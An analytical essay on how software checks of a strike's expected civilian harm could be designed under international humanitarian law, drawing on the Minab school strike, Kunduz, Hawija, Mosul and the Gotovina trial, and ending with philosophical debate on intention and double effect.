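An approval should therefore apply to *a*, the physical settings, not to the target's name. The software can compute a hash of these settings, a short code that changes whenever any of them changes, and the weapon can be designed to arm only if its own settings produce the same code. Exact matching would be too strict for quantities that always vary a little, such as the direction of approach. For those, the software can calculate the harm across a range of values and approve the whole range if the worst case passes.

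The approval should also expire, and it should list the conditions it relied on, such as "no people within 50 metres at 01:55". The first missile turned the boat from a moving vessel with eleven people aboard into a wreck with two, yet an approval for "the boat" would have covered both strikes. Bradley did treat the second strike as a new decision and took advice again, and an expiring approval would force every commander to do the same.

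Refusals need looser matching, because an officer whose request has failed could move the aimpoint by a metre, get a different code and resubmit the request with more persuasive wording. The software should compare each new request with recent refusals by place and time, and treat two attacks with largely overlapping hazard areas as the same attack. If the target's value has risen from "low" to "high" since a refusal an hour earlier, the reviewer should see both requests together, along with the name of the person who changed the value.

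## Checking the data behind the prediction

Tying an approval to one exact attack guards against a change of bomb or hour, but not against a mistake about what is at the aimpoint. The software works from a record of the state of the world, *s*, that somebody compiled earlier, not from *s* itself. If that record is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, however the order is worded.

### What an effects check has to know

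| Fact | Usual source | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is | An entry in a target database, based on images and reports | The building changes use and nobody updates the entry |
| Which protected places are nearby | The no-strike list and a search of recent images | A new school or clinic is missing, or has the wrong coordinates |
| How many people are there | A density table or live observation | People flee, shelter or return, or the observation stops |
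| What the buildings are made of | Images, with an average value for unknown types | Earlier strikes weaken the walls; cellars don't show from above |
| What else could explode or leak | Intelligence about stores and factories | The enemy moves stock in or out |
| Where the weapon will land | Coordinates, and test data on accuracy | The coordinates are poor, or the guidance or a sensor is faulty |

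The facts behind the prediction go out of date at very different speeds. A wall may stand for fifty years, a building may change use in a summer, and a count of the people inside may be wrong within ten minutes. Each input therefore needs its own date, because a single date for all the data would be of very little use to a commander.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a time limit only for images. The analyst has to warn the commander if an image is more than 90 days old. The joint force commander can extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target, but a lack of signs is weak reassurance if nobody has looked for them.

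According to a footnote, the rule does not set a standard for refreshing intelligence databases. A strike can therefore satisfy the rule with last week's photograph even if the database's description of the building is ten years old. The photograph helps only if someone studies it for signs that the description is out of date.

### What the method leaves out

The US method deliberately omits malfunctions, unpredictable passers-by and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs consider secondary explosions, such as those of a weapons cache or fuel tank, impossible to measure or predict consistently, but tell commanders to "remain cognizant" of the risk.

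The reference tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but the harmful radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. The method also requires no estimate for tank guns, or for guns and rockets of up to 105 mm that helicopters and aeroplanes fire directly at a target. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these weapons depends more on where the rounds land than on the size of each explosion. The law of war still applies to these weapons, but a legality check that relied on the official estimate would have no estimate to use.

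Software could fill some of these gaps with rough averages. Suppose 2% of guided bombs go astray and a stray bomb in a certain town causes five casualties on average. Malfunctions then add an average of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 casualties to each one-bomb strike. That is too little to affect any one decision, but it adds up to ten casualties over a hundred strikes.

Nor does the method try to predict misidentification of the target, the cause of most collateral damage incidents.

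### How much one wrong entry changes

Suppose all 1,200 square metres of floor in the block of flats from the earlier casualty example were in the outer half of the weapon's radius, where the method counts a quarter of the occupants as casualties. If the table lists 0.02 people per square metre for flats at the planned hour, the estimate would be 1,200 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 6. If the building is really a school, and the table lists 0.1 people per square metre for schools at that hour, the estimate would be 30. If the record lists the building as purely military, the method counts no civilians there and the estimate would be 0.

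The bomb, the hour and the real building are the same in all three cases. A better model of blast would refine the 6 or the 30, but it couldn't show which figure is right.

Averaging the possible outcomes can hide how much harm a strike might do. If analysts think there is a 5% chance that a supposed barracks is a school, and hitting a school would cause 30 civilian casualties, the expected number is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. That sounds tolerable, but the strike would cause either 0 civilian casualties or 30. The output should give both outcomes and the reason for the doubt, for example "0 if a barracks, 30 if a school; use last confirmed in 2019". An outdated entry that simply lists the building as a barracks shows no doubt, so it doesn't trigger Article 52's presumption of civilian status.

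Long target lists make such errors almost certain. If one military building in a thousand becomes civilian each year, a list of 1,000 targets that nobody has reviewed for seven years will contain about seven wrong entries. If analysts had confirmed every entry within the past 90 days, the expected number would be about 0.25. The rate is invented, but for any small rate, the number of wrong entries grows roughly in proportion to the time since the last review.

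### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The news agency AP, which reconstructed the attack in July, found that after bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, staff began phoning parents to fetch their children. By the time the missiles struck, some children had left and some parents had just arrived, changes that no density table would have captured.

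The school stood in the same walled compound as a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to the base. A former defence official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate such targets years in advance, and that a target may then go unreviewed until someone considers striking it.

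Bloomberg published long investigations of the attack in June and September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a partisan newsletter's summary of the September investigation. It says that by 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

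One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the June findings as reported by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several more times but nobody updated the database entry, which still described a naval facility. A US official similarly told AP that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

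The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, far beyond the 90-day limit, although the current, unpublished edition of the US method may have a different limit. But images from 2019 should already have shown the school if the walls were up by 2017 and the playground was visible in 2018, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Either the images were older than reported, or nobody compared them with the description in the database.

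### Warnings, and what staff expected of Maven

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) summarises a CNN report in which three anonymous sources said that senior officials had received messages warning that the intelligence behind a list of proposed targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. A warning about the whole list wouldn't have singled out Minab, but it would have been a reason to check every entry before using it.

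US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's main AI programme, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

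The pace of the attack left little time to reconsider targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They drew up and reviewed proposed targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds and cuts hours of planning to minutes. According to Erfan, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

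Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for errors human reviewers have missed. The addition suggests that staff had relied on a check the program didn't perform, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the strike.

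Earlier reporting had largely cleared AI of blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. People normally recheck fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images if something seems odd. Nobody seems to know whether anyone requested that comparison at Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That is plausible only if someone sets the software to search. The two accounts fit together reasonably well: people left a false entry in the database, and other people assumed that a program would catch the error.

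Reviewing the list would not have needed many people. If an analyst took 20 minutes to compare one entry with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 entries would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. The 20 minutes is a guess, and hard cases would take longer. Some targeting experts quoted by The Decoder now recommend having software make the comparison and pass only the mismatches to a person, which could shorten the work. Commercial maps contain errors too, so a person should review each mismatch before deciding whether the entry is wrong.

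### The dead and the inquiry

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded, with at least two missiles striking the school and an adjacent pharmacy. According to AP, the group identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths, and its minimum is the firmest figure because it is based on these names. AP reports that Iranian state media settled on a total of 168, whereas CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) attributes to them a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Other reports give about 175.

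CNN's sources said that within a week the US military had completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which then spent months reviewing them.

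In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) repeats this and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the US government had still not admitted carrying out the strike at that point. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, and the published report may change that account.

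Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument looks strong if the reports are right, because the correct information was in the military's files and in public sources. If the software for an effects check accepts a seven-year-old entry without flagging it, an estimate of zero may be arithmetically correct but still fall short of what the law requires. The check should return "cannot assess" when an important input has expired, as it would if the coordinates were missing.

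### Why the no-strike list may repeat the error

A no-strike list should protect a school from a mistake in the target list. The more sensitive of the US list's two categories includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. The other covers homes, markets, power supplies and food stores. Commands must compare the no-strike list with their target lists whenever either changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

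But the no-strike list and the target list can come from the same database. The Joint Chiefs tell regional commands to begin a no-strike list by searching the target database (the Modernized Integrated Database) for certain function codes, including 43410 for hospitals and 49610 for primary and secondary schools. A school miscoded as a naval facility won't appear in the results. When the command then compares the two lists, whether by hand or with faster software, it finds no conflict, because the same wrong entry put the building on the target list and kept it off the no-strike list.

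Under the instruction, staff should give a protected place inside a military base a separate record and assume that it serves a protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. The analyst preparing an estimate should also search the images for protected places missing from the list. Both safeguards would have suited Minab, but they take effect only once someone recognises that a building is a school.

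The rules for updating entries also favour military labels. When a protected site becomes a military target, staff add a second, hostile code to its record. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function within 12 months, the command should have the protected record removed, leaving only the target record. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews after such a change but set no date on which the military label lapses. A designer could make an unconfirmed label change to "unknown" after a fixed period, so that the building regains the benefit of the doubt.

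Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for civilian protection, told AP that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date, and that cuts to the office ended its work on updating the list. An effects check should therefore show when someone last reviewed the list for the area in question, because "no protected site found" has little value if the last review was in 2018, for example.

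### Kunduz: the right description and the wrong building

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to the US military. The intended target was a government intelligence building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

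According to the US military's investigation, the crew had the correct coordinates for that building. The aircraft had moved away from the city to avoid a possible missile, which made its sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed to an open field. The crew then looked nearby for a large building that fitted the description from Afghan troops, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the one that matched the description.

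An effects check on the order would probably have approved it, since the coordinates in the order were correct. A check on the actual aimpoint could have prevented the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters, which had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Software can make that comparison in a fraction of a second, but it needs the gun's aimpoint from the aircraft rather than the coordinates in the order.

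The gunship's weapons also fell within the exclusion for guns of up to 105 mm. The edition of the US method issued two months later would not have required a casualty estimate for those weapons, even if the crew had known what the building was.

### Hawija: the second explosion

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made vehicle bombs. The target was correctly identified and the bombs hit it, but the explosives inside detonated, wrecking much of the surrounding district and killing at least 70 people. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and its partners later counted at least 85 civilian deaths.

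The stock mattered more than the bombs. Under a standard rule of blast physics, the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the mass of explosive. If a bomb containing 90 kilograms of explosive sets off a store of about 11 tonnes, or 125 times as much, the damage radius is five times as large (5³ = 125) and the area at risk is 25 times as large. A house 150 metres away would be outside the bomb's damage radius if that were 35 metres, but inside the store's radius of 175 metres.

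The official method leaves this out because planners rarely know how much is in the store. That is a sound reason not to print a precise figure, but software can still calculate the radius for one, ten and fifty tonnes and show how many homes lie within each. If the commander would reject the attack at ten tonnes, the analysts know they need to find out whether the store holds that much.

A Dutch commission led by former minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported on the strike in January 2025. It concluded that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on American intelligence and procedures and had too little information of its own. The Dutch could decline a target, which in principle provided a second opinion, but they were largely judging the same data as the Americans. A second program would have the same weakness if it drew on the same database as the first.

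### Mosul: people nobody had seen

On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on a building in west Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers on the roof. The building collapsed. The US investigation found that at least 105 civilians died, nearly all of whom were sheltering on the lower floors. Neither the Iraqi troops who asked for the strike nor the Americans who approved it knew the civilians were there. Bad weather had prevented aerial surveillance over the previous two days.

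The investigators concluded that the bomb had also set off explosives the fighters had put in the building, though some residents disputed this. Either way, the estimate would have been far too low. The density tables are usually conservative, but they describe ordinary life, and in a besieged city one house may hold ten families while the street outside is empty.

Observation would have helped less than one might expect. Suppose analysts start with a 50% chance that a house is occupied, and that a drone has a 20% chance each hour of spotting someone if people are inside. If people are inside, the chance of missing them for three hours is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Three hours without a sighting therefore lowers the probability that the house is occupied only from 50% to about 34%. If the people inside are hiding from snipers, the drone is less likely to spot them, and the probability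 stays closer to 50%.

An effects check should record "nobody seen" and "nobody there" as different entries. A "nobody seen" entry should include how many hours the area was observed and whether the sensors could detect people in the places where they would shelter.

### Deliberate deception

Nobody seems to have tried to mislead the attacker at Minab, Kunduz or Hawija, but in other cases an enemy will. Much of this deception is legal, because Article 37 prohibits perfidy but expressly allows camouflage, decoys and misinformation.

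A decoy makes an attack look more valuable than it is. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them. If a copy stands near houses, an effects check may predict the civilian harm correctly while the commander weighs that harm against destroying a launcher that doesn't exist. If a third of the apparent launchers in an area are decoys, the expected advantage of hitting one is two-thirds that of hitting a real launcher. The check can at least report the share of decoys beside the casualty estimate.

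Other tricks distort the estimate of harm. Fighters can leave switched-on phones in an empty building to make it seem full, which may cause a false block. They can also keep real civilians out of sight, which may cause a missed violation. Combining sensors makes deception harder, because a wooden launcher that looks real on camera may not look real on a heat sensor or radar. If a decoy fools each of two sensors 30% of the time and the failures are independent, it fools both 9% of the time. But a careful enemy designs decoys to fool both, so the actual rate would be higher.

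The no-strike list is open to deception too. The Joint Chiefs expect reports of protected places to arrive by fax, phone and email as well as through official channels, and allow commands to list a site before verifying it. This is sensible because a real hospital may be at risk while staff check its details. But an enemy could use this to register a headquarters as a clinic, so an unverified entry should trigger an urgent check and not count as settled.

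Using civilians as shields is illegal under Article 51, but the attacker must still take the usual precautions to protect them. The US Joint Chiefs treat voluntary shields as direct participants in hostilities and leave them out of the casualty estimate. People whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there remain protected, as do people whose status is unknown. If ten people are standing on a bridge, the estimate is therefore 0 if analysts call them volunteers and 10 if they don't know. The ICRC's guidance defines direct participation more narrowly, and treats people who are only a legal obstacle to an air attack as civilians. Sensors can't measure whether people are there willingly, so software should count all ten as likely to die and show separately how many analysts have classified as volunteers.

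Another problem with a fixed casualty limit is that an enemy who learns it can exploit it. If a commander needs special approval for more than ten casualties, the enemy can gain at least a delay by keeping eleven civilians near a headquarters. Keeping the number secret helps for a while, but the enemy can infer it from which targets the attacker leaves alone.

### What a wording check would have made of these strikes

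A check of the orders' wording alone would almost certainly have passed all four attacks. The database listed the Minab target as a naval facility, so any order based on that entry would have described it as one. The Kunduz order described its target as a building that the Taliban had taken. The Hawija target really was a bomb factory, and there really were two snipers on the roof at Mosul. In each case the people who wrote the order appear to have believed it, so there was no evasive phrase or unlawful aim to detect.

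Text outside the request could have helped at Minab, including the 2019 note and the messages about re-vetting the list. A language model that searched intelligence files for everything written about a set of coordinates might have found the note and shown it to an officer. It would have been supplying data for the effects check rather than judging the wording of a request. It would also have needed access to the tool where the analyst left the note, and nobody had connected that tool to the target database.

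## Handling rules that depend on the attacker's purpose

Better data might have stopped any of those four strikes, but it can't reveal a bad reason for an attack. Suppose two officers want to bomb the same munitions factory, next to workers' flats, with the same bomb at the same hour. One wants to cut off the supply of shells, and the other wants only to terrify the workers' families. Or suppose two officers want to burn the same maize field outside a besieged town, one to clear a line of fire and the other to starve the inhabitants. An effects check returns the same estimate for both officers in each pair, though the law may treat them differently.

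### The words that decide

Article 51(2) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* prohibits violence, and threats of it, if the "primary purpose" is to terrorise civilians. Nearly all bombing frightens people nearby, so the rule depends heavily on the word "primary". IRMCT's *Crime of terror*, a digest of rulings from the body that took over the work of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, quotes the committee that considered the draft. The committee excluded from the ban terror that is merely incidental to otherwise lawful acts of war with another primary object. In 2009, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges ruled in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević that terror must be the primary purpose but need not be the only one.

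Read literally, Article 51(2) covers the second officer's attack on the factory, because it applies to any act of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The tribunal's definition of the crime is narrower and also requires an intent to make civilians the object of the violence. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that intent if the officer aims at a real munitions factory and the harm to the flats isn't excessive.

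Threats cause no physical damage, so an effects check cannot distinguish an unlawful threat from a lawful warning that differs only in wording and purpose. For example, a leaflet telling residents to leave by dawn because a strike on the depot is coming may be the warning that Article 57 requires. The leaflet may be an unlawful threat if it instead says that their town will burn unless they leave by then.

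Article 54(2) prohibits destroying crops, livestock, water supplies and similar objects "for the specific purpose of denying them for their sustenance value", and adds "whatever the motive". Purpose is distinct from motive here, so an officer who burns the maize to make hungry townspeople leave breaks the rule even if the officer wants them gone for their own safety. An officer who burns it to clear a line of fire does not have the prohibited purpose.

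Article 54(3) allows attacks on supplies that feed only the enemy's armed forces, and on objects the enemy uses "in direct support of military action". Human Rights Watch's *Rules of War* cites a legal commentary whose examples of such use include a cornfield that hides infiltrating troops and a water tower that serves as an observation post. But the second exception also depends on the attack's effects, and does not cover an attack that may be expected to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move.

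Software can help apply that limit. If the land yields 3 tonnes of maize per hectare and a person eats 200 kilograms a year, a strip of 100 by 500 metres (5 hectares) feeds 75 people. Burning 500 hectares would destroy the food of 7,500. The larger loss could make the attack unlawful whatever the officer's purpose, and it casts doubt on the claim that the officer only wanted a line of fire. The US method for estimating collateral damage would miss this harm because it counts people near the explosion. *Conflict Hunger and International Humanitarian Law*, a British government handbook, says that a proportionality assessment must consider the deaths and injuries expected from destroying objects needed for food.

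An attack can also have more than one purpose. *Protecting the Environment in Armed Conflict* (2023) recounts that in the decade after 1961 the US Air Force sprayed about 20 million gallons of the herbicide Agent Orange over Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. The campaign destroyed over five million acres of forest and about half a million acres of crops. The aim was to leave the enemy without sanctuary. Stripping a forest exposes the troops beneath it, but a rice paddy hides few people, and US officials defended the crop spraying as a way to deny guerrillas food. Article 54, which was adopted later, would now prohibit destroying crops for that purpose unless they fed only enemy forces, which is rarely true of a village's fields.

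Perfidy, under Article 37, means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after inviting trust in some legal protection "with intent to betray that confidence". Suppose a soldier raises a white flag, an enemy patrol walks forward, and the soldier shoots its leader dead. This is perfidy if the flag was a lure. If the soldier meant to surrender and then panicked, the shot and the death are the same, but the soldier had no intent to betray when raising the flag.

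Some violations can be proved by showing either the attacker's intent or the expected effects. Articles 35 and 55 prohibit a method of warfare if the attacker intends severe, lasting and widespread harm to the environment, or if such harm "may be expected". An effects check can apply the second part of that test without knowing the attacker's reasons.

### When a breach is also a crime

A state is responsible for its breaches of IHL, but an individual is criminally responsible only if the breach is also a war crime. Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 8(2)(b)(iv), on disproportionate attacks, depends instead on the attacker's knowledge that the harm will be clearly excessive, so an officer who regrets every civilian death can still commit this crime.

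Article 30 of the Statute sets the general standard for intent. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read the quoted phrase as requiring virtual certainty. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, suggests that knowingly accepting a risk may sometimes be enough, and the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. An officer who ignores a one-in-three chance that a target building is full of families might therefore be guilty if recklessness is enough, but not if virtual certainty is required.

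The criminal rules also have gaps. The Rome Statute contains no separate crime of spreading terror, although a prosecutor can charge an attack on civilians. It covers treacherous killing and wounding but not treacherous capture, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I also prohibits.

### Honest mistakes about the target

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A pilot who mistakes a school for a barracks doesn't intend to attack civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether the pilot's state has still broken the rule of distinction.

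One side argues that distinction depends on what the attacker meant to hit. Under Articles 51 and 52, civilians and civilian objects must not be "the object of attack", which most naturally means what the attacker is trying to hit. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt would also make little sense if the attacker's beliefs were irrelevant. On this view, an honest mistake does not breach distinction, though the attacker may have breached the separate duty to verify the target.

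The other side replies that the building was a school whatever the pilot believed, so the state broke the rule and owes reparation even if nobody committed a crime. A middle position excuses only reasonable mistakes. It has some support in Article 41, which protects a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. The articles on civilians lack those words, and lawyers can read the omission as either a gap to fill or a deliberate choice. The middle position seems to me the most sensible design standard because it gives attackers a reason to check.

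The US response to the attack on the Kunduz hospital did not settle when a mistaken attack violates the law of war. According to *Mistakes in War* (2024), the military disciplined sixteen service members but concluded that the "tragic accident" was not a war crime. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the UCMJ* notes that the investigation blamed human errors and failures of process and equipment, but cited no authority that distinguished "human errors" from a violation of the law of war. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, argue that some so-called mistakes are criminal and that states, too, are legally responsible for preventing some of them. The Minab strike may raise the same dispute.

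Software that runs before an attack can't report a mistake that nobody has discovered, but it can avoid overstating the evidence. For example, it can output "the database lists this building as military, last confirmed in 2019" instead of "this building is military", so that the statement stays true if the building turns out to be a school.

### How an estimate gives a commander knowledge

An effects check can also correct a commander's mistake. Suppose a commander believes the clinic is empty at night, and the software then estimates 11 casualties. If the commander still orders the strike to destroy one spare radio, ignorance is no longer a plausible defence. The estimate and the time it appeared on the screen are evidence of the knowledge that Article 8(2)(b)(iv) requires. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which explains the offences in the Statute, says that courts must assess the commander's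 judgement of excessive harm on the information available at the time, which includes the estimate.

A commander can foresee 11 casualties without wanting any, so knowledge of the harm doesn't prove a purpose of causing it. Some warnings also fall short of knowledge. A warning of a "5% chance that this is a school" is far from virtual certainty, although it should prompt the commander to verify the target.

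If the software uses the maximum population density as a precaution and displays 33 casualties when the analysts expect about 12, the commander will appear from the log to have knowingly accepted 33. This is another reason to display the expected figure beside the maximum.

Some commanders may prefer not to see the harm estimate, but Article 57 requires them to do what is feasible to assess the harm, so deliberate ignorance would be a poor defence. The system should not let them hide the estimate, and it should record who saw which version. Otherwise an analyst may know that families are in the building while the officer who can stop the strike does not. The record can also protect a commander who reasonably relied on a low estimate that later proved wrong.

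### Inferring purpose from shell craters

Commanders rarely confess to an unlawful purpose, so courts infer it. In the Milošević ruling, the appeals judges accepted that they could infer an intent to spread terror from the "nature, manner, timing and duration" of the attacks, among other things. They also accepted as evidence that the attacks were indiscriminate and that civilians were actually terrorized.

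The siege of Sarajevo provided plenty of such evidence. General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around the city for the 23 months to August 1994 (ICTY, 2006). Trial judges at the ICTY, the Yugoslavia tribunal, convicted him of violence intended primarily to spread terror. They found it inconceivable that crimes against civilians had continued for so long without a deliberate decision to let them continue (reproduced by the Global Health and Human Rights Database).

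The judges in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina had to assess about a day and a half of shelling. In August 1995 Croatia launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces. Gotovina's order of 2 August told the artillery to strike the enemy's front line, command posts and similar targets, and to support the advance "by putting the towns" of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac under fire. At least 900 projectiles fell on Knin, and some 20,000 civilians fled the four towns.

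The ICTY (2012) appeal judgment shows that the wording of the order left its meaning unclear. Gotovina's artillery chief, Marko Rajčić, testified that it referred to targets already selected inside the towns. A Dutch artillery expert, Harry Konings, thought soldiers might read it as permission for random shelling. An expert on the law of war said it could be interpreted in several ways.

The trial judges therefore relied heavily on where the shells had landed. If a shell fell within 200 metres of a military target, they presumed that the gunners had aimed at that target. They treated impacts farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In Knin, at least 50 shells had landed 300 to 700 metres from any identified target. At least four fell near the hospital, about 450 metres from the nearest target, and at least one fell near the cemetery, about 700 metres away. The judges convicted Gotovina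 and a second commander, Mladen Markač.

No witness had proposed 200 metres. Konings said that, for a similar gun firing from 14.5 kilometres, internal factors could shift a shell by up to 55 metres, and each of four external factors, such as wind or air temperature, could shift it by 18 to 60 metres. With all these errors at their maximum, adding them gives 295 metres, while the root sum of squares used in the US method gives about 132. The guns shelling Knin stood 25 to 27 kilometres away, where errors would be larger. Rajčić gave lower figures of about 70 to 75 metres in range. A Canadian officer, Andrew Leslie, considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot.

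In November 2012 the appeals chamber unanimously rejected the standard. The trial judges had not linked it to any evidence or explained how they reached it. They had also applied the same standard to all four towns, although the distance to the guns varied by as much as eight kilometres and the rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns.

The chamber then split three to two over the remaining evidence. The majority held that without a reliable margin of error, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. Some might have been aimed at moving vehicles in Knin, where a shell had hit a police car. Gotovina had also offered negligence and malfunction as explanations, according to the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. At a planning meeting before the attack, Gotovina had said of Knin that "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours".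 The majority thought he might have been describing the army's ability rather than its intent, and it acquitted both Gotovina and Markač.

Judge Agius, dissenting, argued that the testimony about accuracy was still relevant after the majority rejected the 200-metre figure. Shells that landed more than 400 metres from any target were outside even the widest margin of error a witness had given. Agius also asked how gunners accurate enough to hit a moving car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. Judge Pocar objected that the majority had rejected one standard without supplying another, whether 400 metres, 100 or zero, and had never tested the shelling against the basic rules of IHL.

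A rough calculation suggests that both sides were partly right. Suppose shells scatter around their targets in a bell-shaped pattern and 90% land within 200 metres. About five of 900 would then land more than 300 metres away by chance. If the 90% radius were 268 metres, the expected number would be 50, so a modest change in the assumed error could explain the number of distant impacts. But even with the larger radius, there would be only about a one in 7,000 chance of any of the 900 landing more than 700 metres away. The calculation ignores faulty shells, moving targets and a wrong wind forecast that shifts a whole salvo, so it can't show that anyone aimed at the cemetery. A single cut-off wastes information because it can count a shell that lands 210 metres away the same as one that lands 700 metres away, although they are very different evidence.

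Nasu (2025) argues that targeting law follows a different logic when applied during operations than when applied in court. The judges had to infer the aimpoints from craters, while software that checks an attack in advance can require the aimpoints to be given. An order to put a town under fire contains none, so an effects check should return it as impossible to assess. This would also help enforce Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. Croatian artillery lists used coordinates precise to a metre, but some of the firing reports were incomplete or in code. A full log would have shown what the gunners were aiming at, but not their purpose in doing so.

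### Whether purpose should matter at all

Philosophers have argued over the same pairs of cases. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held in the *Summa Theologiae* that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence while intending only to survive. The later doctrine allows an act with a foreseen bad effect if it meets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the harm. Deaths in the flats are a side effect for the first officer at the factory, but they are the second officer's means, which the third condition rules out.

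Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked this reasoning in *Self-Defense* (1991). She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She argued that it would be absurd to answer that it depends on whether he intends to destroy the factory or to kill the children. He should consider the target and the likely results, not his own intentions. A bad intention would show something about him without making the raid impermissible.

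T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) by separating whether an act is permissible from criticism of how the agent decided on it. On his account, terror bombing is wrong because the exception that permits deadly force in war covers only force that can reasonably be expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying troops or munitions, with civilian harm kept proportionate and as low as possible. Frightening civilians does not count as such an advantage. A raid that can't be expected to bring one is therefore wrong whatever the pilot intends. If the other conditions hold, a malicious pilot may bomb a munitions factory just as a conscientious one may, but he deserves blame for his reasons.

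Scanlon accepts that intention sometimes matters indirectly. A person's intention can help predict what they will do next, and an insincere promise is wrong partly because of what the speaker intends. Perfidy resembles an insincere promise, so someone who agrees with Scanlon about bombing could still accept Article 37 as it stands.

Defenders of double effect have several replies. William FitzPatrick argued in 2003 that the pilot can apply the doctrine without examining their own intentions, by asking whether a legitimate aim would justify the raid without using the deaths as a means. This answers Thomson's complaint but makes the actual pilot's thoughts less important. Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), argued that the wrong lies in how the attacker treats the victims. The terror bomber involves them in a plan that works only through what happens to them, while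 the other bomber's plan would work just as well if they weren't there.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that someone who intends a result looks for ways to achieve it and rejects plans that would prevent it. The two bombers would therefore plan differently, even though their raids may be identical. If a troop movement would cause the civilians to evacuate, the terror bomber has a reason to cancel the movement and the other bomber does not.

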